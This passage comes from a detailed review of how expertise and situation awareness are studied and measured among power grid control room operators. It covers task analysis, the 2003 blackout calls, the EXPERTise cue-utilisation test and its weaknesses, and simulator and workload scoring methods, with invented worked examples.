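| What to isolate | Crew's report that the branch lies between the recloser and the next switch | Assumes that the first damage the crew finds is the only damage | Exact location on the single-line diagram; how much of the line the crew has patrolled |
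| Whether to supply the estate from Feeder 4 | Load on Feeder 4; cold evening; people about to cook | Checks the present load but not the load at six o'clock | Feeder 4's rating and its forecast load until the repair is finished |
| When to re-energise | Crew has released its clearance and accounted for people, tools and grounds | Hears "the branch is off" and takes it to mean that the line is clear | Every open clearance on that section, including any held by a second crew |

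The last column is a starting point for designing a decision aid's display. The column on novice errors is the least reliable because it contains an expert's guess about other people, and experts may have forgotten what they once found difficult. The team should give a few apprentices the same event and watch what they do.

Analysts can also predict errors by going through a job step by step. Gonçalves, Maciel and colleagues did this in *Electric System Control Room Operators* for the operators who handle low-voltage faults at a distribution company in Ceará, Brazil. They broke the job into steps using interviews, manuals and observation, then asked one experienced operator and one supervisor how each step could go wrong. Of the 30 possible errors they identified, the most common types were omitted checks (27%) and omitted actions (17%). These percentages don't measure how often operators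 make each error. The researchers acknowledge that the method ignores the context in which people work, which may be why only 3% of the errors were in communication, even though operators do the job mainly by talking to field teams.

### What operators learn from field crews

The Sandia researchers used both Applied Cognitive Task Analysis and the Critical Decision Method for the study that Adams and colleagues published in 2015. They also watched operators at work and had them think aloud. In slides from 2014, Burnham and colleagues put the material at more than 30 hours of data from 15 distribution operators in Vermont. (Their final report says 14.)

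The main finding was that operators "rely heavily on field crews" to make plans and decisions when a fault occurs. SCADA can show which device opened, and the operator can work out who has lost power, but SCADA can't show that the next pole is leaning or that a second tree is about to fall on the same stretch of line.

Companies should therefore count questioning crews and judging their reports as diagnostic skills. An operator who reads SCADA well will still have a poor picture of the fault if they ask the crew vague questions or can't tell a confident report from a careful one. Gonçalves and colleagues say that the Brazilian operators also deal mainly with field teams and less with automatic systems, while the reverse is true of their medium- and high-voltage colleagues. The Vermont finding therefore probably applies to much distribution work, but it may be a poor guide to transmission.

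The Sandia team predicted that automation would weaken the relationship between operators and crews, and that operators would diagnose problems more slowly and less accurately as a result. The interviews couldn't test this prediction.

Two studies from the UK extend this idea by treating awareness as spread across everyone and everything involved in a job. In *Distributed situation awareness in command and control*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues (2006) analysed three scenarios on a major UK electricity distribution network. They mapped the knowledge each scenario required and who held, used and passed on each piece. The participants' awareness differed but was complementary. In the invented outage on Feeder 7, the crew knows what the branch has done to the line, the operator knows how much load Feeder 4 can take, and the switching order records which steps are complete. Together they have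 enough information to restore power safely, although nobody has all of it.

Salmon, Stanton and colleagues (2008), in *Representing situation awareness in collaborative systems*, conclude that researchers should study the coordinated behaviour of the whole system instead of taking the individual as the unit of analysis. This is good practical advice for interviewers. If they talk only to operators, they will hear answers like "the crew told me where it was" and will have to ask the crew how they knew. The advice is less helpful for deciding whether a particular operator is ready to work alone, since that still depends on the individual.

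### The 2003 blackout calls

Transmission operators have no crew beside most of their network, but they too get much of their awareness from other people. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Recordings of what operators said to each other that day survive from the investigation.

*Human Factors for Situation Assessment in Power Grid Operations* (Guttromson, Greitzer and colleagues, 2007) draws on 619 pages of telephone transcripts, which cover 10:00 to 17:18 and include more than 400 speakers from over 50 organisations. The researchers chose nine conversations that represented frequent activities and analysed them exchange by exchange. They also studied interviews with eight experts from the blackout investigation and conducted four interviews of their own.

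Nearly a third of the exchanges were greetings or checks that the caller had reached the right person. Of the remaining exchanges that mattered, some concerned the physical state of the grid, such as whether a line had tripped or how heavily it was loaded. The others concerned the actions people had taken or planned in response, what they expected to happen and how long it would take.

The calls about the physical state are puzzling because operators were asking for information that their displays could have shown them. Guttromson and colleagues say in one place that the information was available on displays, and in another only that it could have been. It is therefore unclear whether the problem lies in how operators used their displays or whether they had to phone because the information wasn't there.

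Their list of reasons suggests that both happened. Some control rooms received little data from their neighbours. Where the data existed, an operator might not know whether a number was measured or estimated, or how old it was. Such doubts were reasonable, and phoning to check a number is sometimes what a good operator should do. The state estimator at MISO, the organisation that oversaw reliability across much of the Midwest, was not running properly that day, and nobody discovered the problem for several hours.

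Even with perfect data, operators would still call each other about actions. A display can show that a neighbour's line is open, but only the neighbour can tell them about a plan to close it in ten minutes. Guttromson and colleagues found few tools, if any, that helped operators share this kind of information.

They also found that operators and coordinators treated some readings beyond the usual limits as normal, because such readings were common. This is a problem for recognition-primed decisions, which rely on experience to teach people what is typical. If a network often runs outside its limits, an experienced operator may learn to see nothing wrong.

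Guttromson and colleagues conclude that operators need a shared view of the grid, whereas Salmon and colleagues found people working with different views that fitted together. These findings are compatible up to a point, because operators need to know about any action that could upset their own plan, but not everything their neighbours know. The evidence doesn't settle how much sharing is enough. The researchers chose nine conversations because they looked typical. These can show what operators talk about, but not how often, or whether better displays would have made the calls unnecessary.

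### The restoration scenario

A year later, Greitzer and Podmore tried to trace operators' thinking through a single problem. In their scenario, the grid has broken up after a large outage and restoration has been under way for days. The operators want to reconnect the West system, which is running as an electrical island, to the Central system. Voltage is too high at the Homer substation in the West and too low at the Moses substation in Central, so they have to bring the two voltages closer together before they can close the breakers that join the systems.

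The operators first try to raise the voltage at Moses with a generator in the East. The voltage doesn't change, although SCADA shows the breakers on the connecting line as closed. Someone goes to look and finds one of them open. A faulty micro-switch had been sending the wrong position.

The operators solve this using the line between Homer and Moses. A long, lightly loaded high-voltage line behaves like a capacitor and raises the voltage wherever it is connected. This one is connected at Homer, where the voltage is already too high, and open at Moses. The operators disconnect it at Homer and connect it at Moses, which lowers the voltage at Homer and raises it at Moses. They can then join the two systems at Homer.

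Greitzer and Podmore listed the objects mentioned in the conversation (72, such as "line capacitance") and the actions discussed (55 combinations, such as "isolate line"). They also listed 42 statements about the state of the system, of which 32 describe the present and only nine concern the future. Finally, they coded each speaker's statements by level of situation awareness and marked places where a speaker could have shown understanding but didn't.

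Nobody mentioned the line's capacitance until step 82, but then everyone quickly accepted the idea. This suggests that the operators already understood the principle but had not connected it with the problem. Practice at spotting situations where capacitance is useful might have helped them, but a lecture on it would not have helped much.

But it isn't clear that any operator thought this way. Greitzer and Podmore describe the text both as a transcript of operators in a simulated scenario and as a script that industry experts developed. If the experts wrote the dialogue, the idea comes at step 82 because they put it there. The counts also give the crucial insight the same weight as "update status boards", so an analyst has to understand the solution already to see which of the 55 actions mattered.

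Greitzer and Podmore propose that a competent operator should understand every object and action on the method's list, so a trainer can go through it with an apprentice to find gaps in their knowledge. A later article, *Naturalistic Decision Making for Power System Operators*, presents the work as the first to apply recognition-primed decision making to operator training. Greitzer and Podmore say that more scenarios are needed to find out whether this one is typical.

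### What experts can't tell an interviewer

People forget details and revise their memories without realizing it. An operator who has since learned where a fault was may sincerely recall having been sure of the location from the start. SCADA logs and phone recordings can correct the times and order of events, but no log records what the operator noticed. Interviewing operators early leaves less time for their memories to change.

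Studies in this area all use few cases. The Sandia team built its timeline from one outage, Greitzer and Podmore used one scenario, and Salmon and colleagues analysed three. Asking operators for memorable incidents also skews the sample towards dramatic ones. An operator who moves load off a vulnerable feeder before a storm, so that nobody loses power, may have shown more skill than one who handles a large outage well, but has no incident to recount. Interviewers should also ask about near misses and uneventful storms.

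The hardest problem is that experts do some things without being aware of them. Greitzer and Podmore acknowledge that experts find it hard to put their skills into words, especially away from the job, and argue that a realistic simulator with several operators overcomes this because the operators have to explain their thinking to each other. This probably helps, but people tell colleagues what those colleagues need to hear. An operator who glances at a voltage, finds it normal and moves on won't mention it. In Greitzer and Podmore's model, highly experienced people respond to familiar cues automatically and subconsciously, so a transcript of a simulator session is likely to miss the part of the work they do best. The method also can't help much with a distribution operator who works alone at night.

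Experts may also give a plausible reason for a decision that isn't the one they acted on. The operator on Feeder 7 might credit the flash a caller reported, when they had already decided based on the recloser's history. Researchers can test this by running the same event with other operators of similar experience, leaving out the two earlier recloser operations, and checking whether they still send the crew to the bridge.

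## Testing how operators read cues

Rerunning an event without one cue can show whether operators rely on it, but each cue needs its own version of the scenario, and an experienced operator may know hundreds of cues. Some researchers therefore test operators more quickly and indirectly, by scoring them on short tasks that should be easier for someone with the right cues in memory. These tasks are meant to measure *cue utilisation*, which is how well a person picks out the features that matter, connects them with the events they signal and applies those connections.

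The best-studied test of this kind for grid operators is EXPERTise, short for EXPERT Intensive Skills Evaluation. Mark Wiggins, a psychologist at Macquarie University in Sydney, developed it as software that researchers can adapt to any job involving diagnosis, according to the university's *On cue*. The test measures behaviour because, Wiggins argues, cues differ from person to person and people use them unconsciously.

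Simulators also show how operators behave. But *Sustaining Situational Assessment in Electrical Network Power Control* (Wiggins, Auton and colleagues, 2024) points out that realistic scenarios are expensive and take so long that each operator sees only a few. Two operators may also solve the same problem in different ways, which makes their performance hard to compare.

### The five tasks

*Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption During Regular Operational Tasks* (Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues, 2019) describes the distribution edition, which has five tasks. The transmission edition that Wiggins and colleagues used has four tasks.

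| Task | Distribution edition | Transmission edition | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 6 substation diagrams | 18 single-line diagrams and 19 lists of alarms | Response time (shorter is better) |
| Recognition | 10 diagrams, each shown for 20 to 60 seconds | None | Number correct |
| Association | 13 pairs of phrases, each shown for 2 seconds | 18 pairs, each shown for half a second | Variance of ratings divided by average response time |
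| Discrimination | 2 scenarios | 2 scenarios with 19 features to rate | Variance of ratings |
| Prioritisation | 2 scenarios, 90 seconds to gather information | 4 scenarios, 60 seconds each | Share of items opened in listed order (lower is better) |

In the **identification** task, the operator sees a diagram with a problem, such as a failed transformer or a voltage that is too high, and clicks on the area of greatest concern as quickly as possible. In the transmission edition, the operator must also find the open circuit breaker alarm in a list of other alarms. Operators who have learned what a transformer failure looks like should go almost straight to it, while others must search the diagram piece by piece.

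In the **recognition** task, the operator looks at a diagram and, after it disappears, chooses the condition it showed from five options. One option might be that the substation has lost all its indications. Remembering every breaker position is difficult, but an operator who recognises the pattern only has to remember what it means.

For the **association** task, two phrases appear briefly and the operator rates how closely they are related. One pair in the transmission edition is "voltage depression" and "loss of interconnector" (a line joining two networks). Wiggins, Brouwers and colleagues (2014), in *Trait-based cue utilization and initial skill acquisition*, explain why variance in the ratings should reflect cues. Experience sharpens the links in memory, so ratings move towards the two ends of the scale, while an unsure newcomer will give many pairs a 3 or a 4. Dividing the variance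 by response time gives faster operators a higher score.

The **discrimination** task presents a detailed problem, such as a hot air balloon caught in overhead wires. The operator chooses a first response, then rates from 1 to 10 how important each feature of the scenario was to that choice. An operator with good cues should rate a few features very high and dismiss others. Sturman and colleagues give no time limit for this task.

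In the **prioritisation** task, the operator gets only a brief report, for example that a line has tripped or that a member of the public has made an emergency call. A list of buttons opens more information, but there isn't time to read it all. Operators who know what matters will go straight to it, while those who don't will probably start at the top and work down.

These are reasonable ideas about how experts behave, but most of the scores don't depend on being right. In the distribution edition, only the recognition score counts correct answers. In the association task, an operator who alternated between 1 and 6 without reading the phrases would have a very high variance and a very short response time, and would outscore any expert who read them. Opening the buttons at random also gives an excellent prioritisation score, because with 13 buttons only about one move in 13 would follow the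 listed order by chance.

Few operators would do this in a training session, and any who did would get a low recognition score, since guessing gets about two out of ten. An operator who is decisive but mistaken is a more realistic problem. Operator C, for example, ranked the faulty sensor above the live wire but would still get a high discrimination score. That score is similar to the numerator of the CWS index, but it doesn't check whether the operator would give the same ratings again.

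### From raw scores to groups

Seconds, correct answers and variances are in different units, so researchers convert each score into a z-score, which measures how far the operator is from the group's average in standard deviations:

z = (x − m) / s

where x is the operator's raw score, m is the group's mean and s is its standard deviation. For response time and the share of items opened in order, it helps to reverse the sign so that a positive number is always better. The operators and numbers below are invented, with z-scores in brackets.

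| Task | Mean | SD | Operator D | Operator E | Operator F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification (seconds) | 10 | 4 | 6 (+1.0) | 12 (−0.5) | 14 (−1.0) |
| Recognition (correct out of 10) | 6 | 2 | 7 (+0.5) | 5 (−0.5) | 10 (+2.0) |
| Association (variance / seconds) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 (+0.5) | 0.8 (−0.5) | 1.4 (+1.0) |
| Discrimination (variance) | 6 | 3 | 9 (+1.0) | 4.5 (−0.5) | 3 (−1.0) |
| Prioritisation (share in order) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 (+1.0) | 0.80 (−0.5) | 0.90 (−1.0) |
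| **Mean z-score** | | | **+0.8** | **−0.5** | **0.0** |

In their 2024 study, Wiggins and colleagues took the mean of the z-scores, as in the last row. This makes Operator F exactly average overall, although F is far from average on every task. A trainer would learn more from the separate scores, which show that F recognises conditions perfectly but is slow to find a fault and reads the information in whatever order it appears.

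Most earlier studies used cluster analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar profiles. In k-means, a common version, the researcher first chooses the number of groups. The computer places a centre for each group, assigns every person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group.

Suppose this ends with one centre at +0.5 on every task and the other at −0.3. The squared distance from F to the higher centre is

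(−1.5)² + 1.5² + 0.5² + (−1.5)² + (−1.5)² = 9.25

and the distance to the lower centre, worked out in the same way, is 8.45. F therefore joins E in the lower group. If F's importance ratings had varied as much as the average operator's, the distances would have been 7.25 and 8.05, and F would have joined D in the higher group. A modest change on one task can thus move someone near the boundary from one group to the other.

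Both methods compare operators with each other rather than with a standard. If everyone in the group started finding faults twice as fast, all the z-scores for identification would stay the same.

### Evidence from grid operators

*An objective approach to identifying diagnostic expertise among power system controllers* (Loveday, Wiggins and colleagues, 2013) provides the most direct evidence that the test measures diagnostic skill, and some of the earliest. The researchers gave four cue-based tasks during in-service training to 65 operators with a wide range of industry experience. Cluster analysis sorted the operators into three groups, which the researchers took to be novices, competent operators and experts. The groups also differed in diagnostic performance.

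This result matters more than the clusters because a company wants to know who can diagnose a fault. But it comes from comparing people at a single point in time, so it doesn't show that an operator who scores well today will make fewer mistakes next year. Groups are also easier to tell apart when a sample includes many newcomers, and distinguishing an apprentice from a veteran is less useful than distinguishing between two qualified operators.

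*Cues and cue-based processing* (2014) reports the next step, which was to test 112 operators across four transmission organisations. It presents comparing operators with each other as an advantage, because nobody has to decide what counts as an acceptable score and a manager can see which of the four tasks an operator finds hardest. This is fair for planning training, but a manager deciding whether someone may work alone at night needs an absolute standard, because the best operator in a weak control room may still not be good enough.

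A larger comparison group solves part of this problem. *Evaluating situation assessment in distributed network electricity control* (2020) pooled results from 320 operators at 11 distribution companies, collected in three phases. A company with a dozen operators can now compare them with several hundred others and find out whether its whole control room is below average. But these norms still don't show what score an operator needs to do the job safely.

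Several studies then tested whether the scores predict how well operators sustain attention. In *Cue-based processing capacity, cognitive load and the completion of simulated short-duration vigilance* (2014), Small, Wiggins and Loveday gave transmission operators and engineering students a short vigilance task. Cue utilisation was related to how participants' response times changed over the task, even after the researchers controlled for experience.

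Two later experiments with Australian distribution operators used a longer visual search task based on their work. *Cue utilisation predicts control room operators' performance in a sustained visual search task* (2019) reports that operators with higher cue utilisation responded faster in both experiments but were no more accurate. It is encouraging that they didn't trade accuracy for speed. But two of the five tasks in the cue utilisation test already reward speed, so the experiments may partly show that people who respond quickly on one computer task also do so on another.

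The search task is also a stand-in. Sturman (2019), a doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, validated it against simulated rail control. People whose responses slowed during the search also tended to slow during 30- and 45-minute rail tasks. The search is therefore a reasonable measure of sustained attention, but finding a target on a screen is very different from working out why a feeder has tripped.

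These tasks are all visual, but distribution operators get much of their information by phone. *The Relationship Between Visual and Auditory Cue Utilization* covers 89 operators from twelve Australian distribution companies, who took EXPERTise and a separate listening test. In the listening test, they had to notice when a speaker had not understood a message. The cues were a rising tone at the end of a phrase, fillers such as "um", and mistakes in reading a message back.

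The two abilities were only partly related, so an operator can be good at reading diagrams and still miss the hesitation in the voice of a crew member who has been told to open a switch. The Vermont operators relied heavily on field crews, so a company that uses EXPERTise should test listening separately.

### Measuring effort during a shift

Sturman and colleagues extended the research to working control rooms to test whether operators with higher cue utilisation use less mental effort in their ordinary work. If so, these operators should have more attention to spare when something goes wrong.

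The participants were 38 distribution operators, all men, from four Australian control rooms. On average they had 8.8 years' experience as operators and 19.9 years in power distribution. They first took EXPERTise online, and cluster analysis put 14 in a higher cue utilisation group and 24 in a lower one. They then wore eye-tracking glasses and a forehead sensor while they carried on monitoring the network, for 20 minutes near the start of a shift and 20 minutes near the end.

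The sensor shines near-infrared light into the area above the right eyebrow and estimates how much of the haemoglobin there carries oxygen. The researchers measured a resting level while the operator sat quietly before each session, and took a bigger rise above that level as a sign of greater mental effort. Because some sessions were busier than others, they also adjusted the results for how demanding the operators said the work had been.

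| | Higher cue utilisation (14) | Lower cue utilisation (24) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in oxygenation, first session | 1.10% | 2.21% | 0.029 |
| Rise in oxygenation, second session | 0.95% | 2.23% | 0.038 |
| Years as an operator | 8.1 | 9.2 | 0.487 |
| Years in power distribution | 16.0 | 22.2 | 0.056 |

(The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05.)

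Oxygenation rose about twice as much in the group with lower cue utilisation, but individuals in the two groups overlapped considerably. Judging by the means and spreads, if we picked one operator at random from each group, the one with lower cue utilisation would show the bigger rise about seven times in ten. The second session is weaker confirmation than it looks because the same 38 people took part in both.

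The researchers expected operators with higher cue utilisation to look at fewer places, closer together, because those operators would know where to look. But eye tracking showed no significant differences in how often the operators' eyes came to rest, how far apart those points were or how far the eyes jumped between them. The study gives no evidence that operators with higher scores search more efficiently, though they may still take in more from the same glance.

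The gap between the groups didn't grow significantly over the 20 minutes, so the data don't support Sturman and colleagues' conclusion that operators with higher cue utilisation probably use up their mental resources more slowly. Twenty minutes may be too short to see such a difference, since a shift lasts many hours.

A small rise in oxygenation is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the operator found the work easy or wasn't trying very hard. The two groups gave similar ratings for workload, including effort, which is somewhat at odds with the second explanation. But nobody measured how well the operators did the work. A record of alarms missed or misread during the sessions would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

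The paper is also inconsistent about the test scores. The text lists discrimination both among the tasks that separated the groups and among those that did not. In the table, identification (p = 0.012), recognition (0.005) and association (0.001) separated the groups, while discrimination (0.338) and prioritisation (0.117) did not. The first mention of discrimination in the text should probably read "association".

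The direction of the prioritisation score is harder to explain. In the methods, opening items in the listed order is a sign of *lower* cue utilisation, but in the results the higher group did this more, scoring +0.39 against −0.23 in the table. The researchers may have reversed the sign so that a positive score meant better performance and then described it wrongly, but they didn't reverse the identification score in the same table. Until someone clears this up, the study can't support any claim about how prioritisation relates to effort.

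Discrimination and prioritisation each had only two scenarios, fewer than any other task, so one odd answer makes a big difference to either score. *Cues and cue-based processing* suggests using the separate task scores to plan training, but managers who do so should be wary of these two.

### Years of experience and test scores

The average operator in Sturman and colleagues' study would count as an expert by the Vermont operators' rule of 7 to 9 years in the control room. Yet nearly two-thirds of the participants were in the lower group. That group had slightly more years in the control room than the other group and about six more in the industry. Neither difference was significant, although the difference in industry experience came close.

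Other studies have also found a weak link between experience and test scores. Wiggins and colleagues tested 21 transmission operators twice, a year apart, and years of experience explained only 2% of the variance in the second set of scores. *Pattern recognition as an indicator of diagnostic expertise* (Loveday, Wiggins and colleagues, 2013) found only weak correlations between scores and experience in two different occupations.

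The most detailed figures come from outside the grid. In *Identifying Diagnostic Experts*, Loveday, Wiggins and colleagues gave a medical edition of the test to 50 staff in children's intensive care with 3 to 26 years' experience there. No correlation between experience and a task score was stronger than 0.33, so experience explained at most about 11% of the variance in scores on any task.

Experience may still make a difference. Nearly everyone in these samples was qualified, and a study that leaves out beginners can't show how much people learn in their first few years. With 21 or 38 people, researchers could also easily miss a moderate relationship. Wiggins and colleagues mention earlier work in power control in which people with higher cue utilisation had more experience, and they describe the relationship in previous research as low to moderate. Experience probably helps a great deal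 at first and then becomes a poor guide to skill, much as Ericsson found in other fields.

The test may also miss part of what experienced operators know. Sturman and colleagues used generic substations because the participating companies have different display systems. This makes the test fair between companies, but it doesn't measure what an operator has learned about the weak points of one network over twenty years.

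The eye-tracking data suggest that experience does change how operators work. In both sessions, operators with more years of experience moved their gaze more often and kept it within a smaller area. Cue utilisation did not predict either behaviour. A company that measured expertise by EXPERTise score instead of years of experience might therefore lose some information, even though years are a poor measure on their own.

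### Whether the groups are real

K-means will divide operators' scores into two groups whenever it is set to find two, so getting two groups doesn't prove that there are two kinds of operator. It would likewise divide any crowd into tall and short people, although most people are somewhere in the middle. Significance tests on the tasks used to form the groups don't help much, because the method chooses groups that differ on those tasks.

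The number of groups has varied between studies. Loveday and colleagues found three among the 65 power operators. They expected two among the intensive care staff, because everyone was qualified, and found two, which they called "experienced non-experts" and "genuine experts". The analysis cannot show that the second group were genuine experts, because even 50 equally skilled people would have had a lower-scoring half.

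The groups also differ on things outside the test, such as diagnostic performance or oxygenation. This is the best argument for treating them as distinct, but it shows only that the scores carry some information. If skill varies smoothly from one operator to the next, a higher and a lower group will still differ on anything related to skill. The mean score that Wiggins and colleagues used in 2024 is therefore safer, because it doesn't treat two people on either side of a boundary as different types.

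Group membership isn't very stable either. Wiggins, Brouwers and colleagues cite a retest of power control operators after six months, where agreement between the two classifications was κ = 0.59. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. With two groups of equal size, 0.59 would mean that about one operator in five changed group. Some may really have improved or got worse, but a label this changeable is a poor basis for career decisions.

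### From test scores to operating errors

Wiggins and colleagues call cue utilisation a "proxy measure" for the capacity for situational assessment, which is useful only if it predicts that capacity. No published grid study appears to compare operators' cue utilisation scores with their switching errors, missed alarms or restoration times. Sturman and colleagues suggest that performance is more likely to decline in operators with lower cue utilisation, but they infer this from oxygenation and from other research linking mental resources to error.

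Studies of other occupations come a little closer to measuring errors at work. In *Cue Utilization and Broad Indicators of Workplace Expertise* (2014), Loveday, Wiggins and Searle found that software engineers with higher cue utilisation managed errors better when solving development problems. Their colleagues were also more likely to nominate them as experts. The result on errors is more persuasive, since colleagues' nominations can be a poor guide to accuracy.

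It is also unclear how much of the score reflects knowledge of the job. Wiggins, Brouwers and colleagues gave 51 students a driving edition of EXPERTise, then had them practise landing a simulated aircraft, which none of them had done before. On the fourth attempt, students with higher cue utilisation landed an average of 0.37 kilometres from the target, compared with 0.53 for the others. Driving skill is little help in landing a plane, so the test may partly measure how quickly a person picks up patterns of any kind.

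*Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load in Novel Task Performance* reports two experiments in which neither cognitive ability nor cognitive style was related to response times on the new task. This makes general intelligence a less likely alternative explanation, but no comparable check seems to exist for grid operators. The explanation matters for training because an operator who lacks a particular cue can learn it, whereas one who is slow to learn cues in general may need much more practice.

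People with high scores may even be more prone to certain mistakes. *Cue-utilisation typologies and pilots' pre-flight and in-flight weather decision-making* (Wiggins, Azar and colleagues, 2014) reports on 20 pilots who flew a simulated flight in steadily worsening weather. Pilots with higher cue utilisation were more likely to continue as planned, while those with lower cue utilisation were more likely to descend or turn away. Continuing isn't always wrong, but the researchers relate the result to plan-continuation errors, in which people stick to a plan after changing conditions have made it unsuitable.

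In another Macquarie thesis, which went online in 2022, Brouwers found that people who detect patterns quickly can be misled by them in settings that are usually regular, as control rooms often are. An operator who has seen branches cause twenty recloser openings in high wind may be the quickest to blame a branch for the next one, even when the real cause is a cracked insulator. Operators score higher on EXPERTise for making that first judgement quickly, but the test has no task in which later evidence contradicts it. Adding one would be sensible.

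A company can reasonably use the test now to decide what kind of practice to offer an operator, but should not use it to decide whom to hire or promote. Sturman and colleagues suggest using it to select job applicants, but someone who has never worked in a control room has had little chance to learn the cues it covers. Operators who know that promotion depends on the score also have a reason to try to raise it by answering fast and using the ends of every scale.

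### Independent checks

Nearly all the evidence comes from one research group. Wiggins developed the test and either co-wrote most of the grid studies or led the projects behind them. Some of the papers have a co-author at the University of Adelaide, but they aren't independent confirmation, because that co-author helped to develop EXPERTise 2.0, according to the university's page *Dr Jaime Auton*. Industry has paid for part of the work. TransGrid, an Australian transmission company, co-funded the study of intensive care staff.

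This doesn't make the findings wrong. A small field needs someone to build the tests, and few other researchers can get hundreds of operators to take one. The group has also published results that don't fit its theory, such as the eye-tracking data and the finding about pilots who flew on. But developers make many choices about scoring, such as whether to use clusters or means and how many groups to ask for. Only an outside team that fixed these choices in advance could show that the results don't depend on them.

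Outside researchers could start by requesting access to Macquarie University's *Cue Utilisation Performance Data* (2012), which records scores collected between 2009 and 2012 from power operators and people in several other occupations. They could check whether the scores form groups or vary smoothly, and whether the tasks that reward speed account for most of the differences.

As of late 2026, there appears to be no independent replication with grid operators, and no newer grid study than the one Wiggins and colleagues published in 2024. They call for a larger replication. The most useful one would record operators' scores first and then follow their diagnoses of real faults for a year or two. The people judging those diagnoses would not know the scores.

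## Measuring performance in simulators and estimating error

Hard faults are rare, and no two operators get quite the same one, so a company that relies on real events may wait years to compare its staff. A simulator lets the company give every operator the same fault and record the whole response, including the switching and phone calls that EXPERTise leaves out. Analysts also try to use an operator's working conditions to estimate how likely an error is. The resulting probabilities look precise, but those available for the grid come mostly from nuclear power plants.

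### Scoring a simulated outage

Take the earlier example of a tree that falls on the half of Feeder 1 nearer the substation. An assessor could score five things.

- **Time to detect.** The clock starts when the breaker opens and stops at the operator's first relevant question or action. Acknowledging the alarm is a poor stopping point, because people can silence an alarm without reading it.
- **Correct diagnosis.** At set points, the operator says what has failed, where, and on what evidence. The assessor compares this with the fault in the simulator.
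- **Safe switching sequence.** Before the test, experienced operators list the steps that must come in a fixed order and the actions nobody may take, such as re-energising a line before the crew has released its clearance. One forbidden action should fail the scenario, however good the rest was.
- **Load lost.** On a distribution network, this is customers multiplied by hours without power. On a transmission network, it is usually megawatt-hours.
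- **Communication.** From the recordings, the assessor checks whether the operator named the right device, had the crew repeat the instruction and corrected any mistake in the repetition.

These scores can conflict. Suppose Feeder 1 has 1,000 customers, 600 of them on the far half, and the repair takes 100 minutes whatever the operator does. Operator G reroutes power to the far half after 20 minutes, and Operator H after 40.

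G: 600 × 20/60 + 400 × 100/60 = 200 + 667 = 867 customer-hours

H: 600 × 40/60 + 400 × 100/60 = 400 + 667 = 1,067 customer-hours

The 667 customer-hours depend on the repair, so the assessor should leave them out. G did twice as well as H on the rest. But suppose H was waiting for the crew's report while G guessed which half the tree was on. If the tree had been on the far half, G would have connected Feeder 2 to the fault.

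A lucky guess scores well on load lost, so the assessor also needs to know what evidence G had. A good test would include a second scenario that starts with the same alarms but has the tree on the other half. It's also better to report the five scores separately, because a total would let G's speed make up for guessing.

### What the operator understood

An operator can understand a fault and still choose a poor remedy, or choose a good one with little understanding of the fault. Researchers therefore measure situation awareness separately from the operator's choice of remedy, usually by asking the operator questions during the scenario.

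In the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the simulator freezes at a moment the operator can't predict and the screens go blank. The operator then answers questions at the three levels of awareness, such as which devices are open, which half of the feeder the fault is on, and whether Feeder 2 will still be within its rating at six o'clock. The assessor marks the answers against the simulator's data and resumes the scenario.

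Freezing the simulator to question operators tests what they hold in memory, which isn't quite what the job requires. A good operator may not remember the load on Feeder 2, because it is always on the screen, but may know exactly when to look at it. Freezing also interrupts the work, and after the first freeze operators may start memorising readings in case of another. Nobody can use the method on a live shift.

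The Situation Present Assessment Method leaves the screens on and questions the operator while the scenario runs. The assessor asks whether the operator is ready for a question, then asks it, and times both responses. A slow "yes" suggests that the operator is busy, and a slow answer suggests that they don't know where to find the information. The method suits control rooms, where people phone with questions anyway. But a question can draw the operator's attention to something they had missed. An operator who hears "How close is Feeder 2 to its rating?" will probably check it, even if they had forgotten about it until then. Operators may also put questions off when they are busiest, which leaves less data on the most important moments.

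Both methods cover only what the scenario's designer thought to ask. They also measure awareness as one person's knowledge, whereas Salmon and colleagues found it spread across operators, crews and documents. An assessor shouldn't mark an operator down for not knowing the state of a pole that only the crew can see, but could reasonably ask the operator who would know.

*Enhancing situation awareness in power system control centers* (Panteli, Kirschen and colleagues, 2013) describes how insufficient awareness affects operators' decisions and grid reliability. This is a good reason to measure awareness, but a high awareness score does not replace checking what the operator did.

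### How hard the work felt

The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, the operator rates six kinds of demand from 0 to 100. The operator also picks which demand contributed more to the workload in each of the 15 possible pairs. A demand's weight is the number of times the operator picks it, so the weights add up to 15.

workload = Σ wᵢrᵢ / 15

Here rᵢ is the rating for a demand and wᵢ is its weight. In this invented example, an operator has just finished a simulated storm.

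| Demand | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Own performance (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| **Total** | **290** | **15** | **970** |

The weighted score is 970/15, or about 65. Many researchers skip the weights and take a simple average, which here is 290/6, or about 48. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so a report should state which one it used.

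Operators rate their workload afterwards, so two frantic minutes in a quiet hour can have little effect on the average. A low score may mean that the operator found the event easy or that they missed the hard part. Workload scores therefore mean little without a performance score, which was also a problem with Sturman and colleagues' measurements of oxygenation.

In *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022) reduced the averaging problem by having operators rate each phase of a scenario separately. They studied three operators at the Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the transmission system across eastern and south-eastern Australia. They chose a different questionnaire, the Workload Profile, because it covers listening and speaking as well as looking and thinking. They also measured heart rate variability, which tends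 to fall as mental load rises.

In one training scenario, two lines failed and left miners stuck underground, then sparks on a major line forced the operators to take it out of service, and finally a bushfire cut the last connection between two states. Unexpected events like these raised the operators' workload above its normal level. The control room itself caused part of the increase, because operators had to look back and forth between distant screens and search hundreds of Word documents for the right procedure. A designer can fix problems like these, so workload measures are probably more useful for improving a control room than for ranking its operators.

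The electrodes on the operators' wrists rubbed against the desk, so the researchers had to throw away some of the heart data. Only one operator at a time could wear the eye-tracking glasses, and nobody could recalibrate them during a session.

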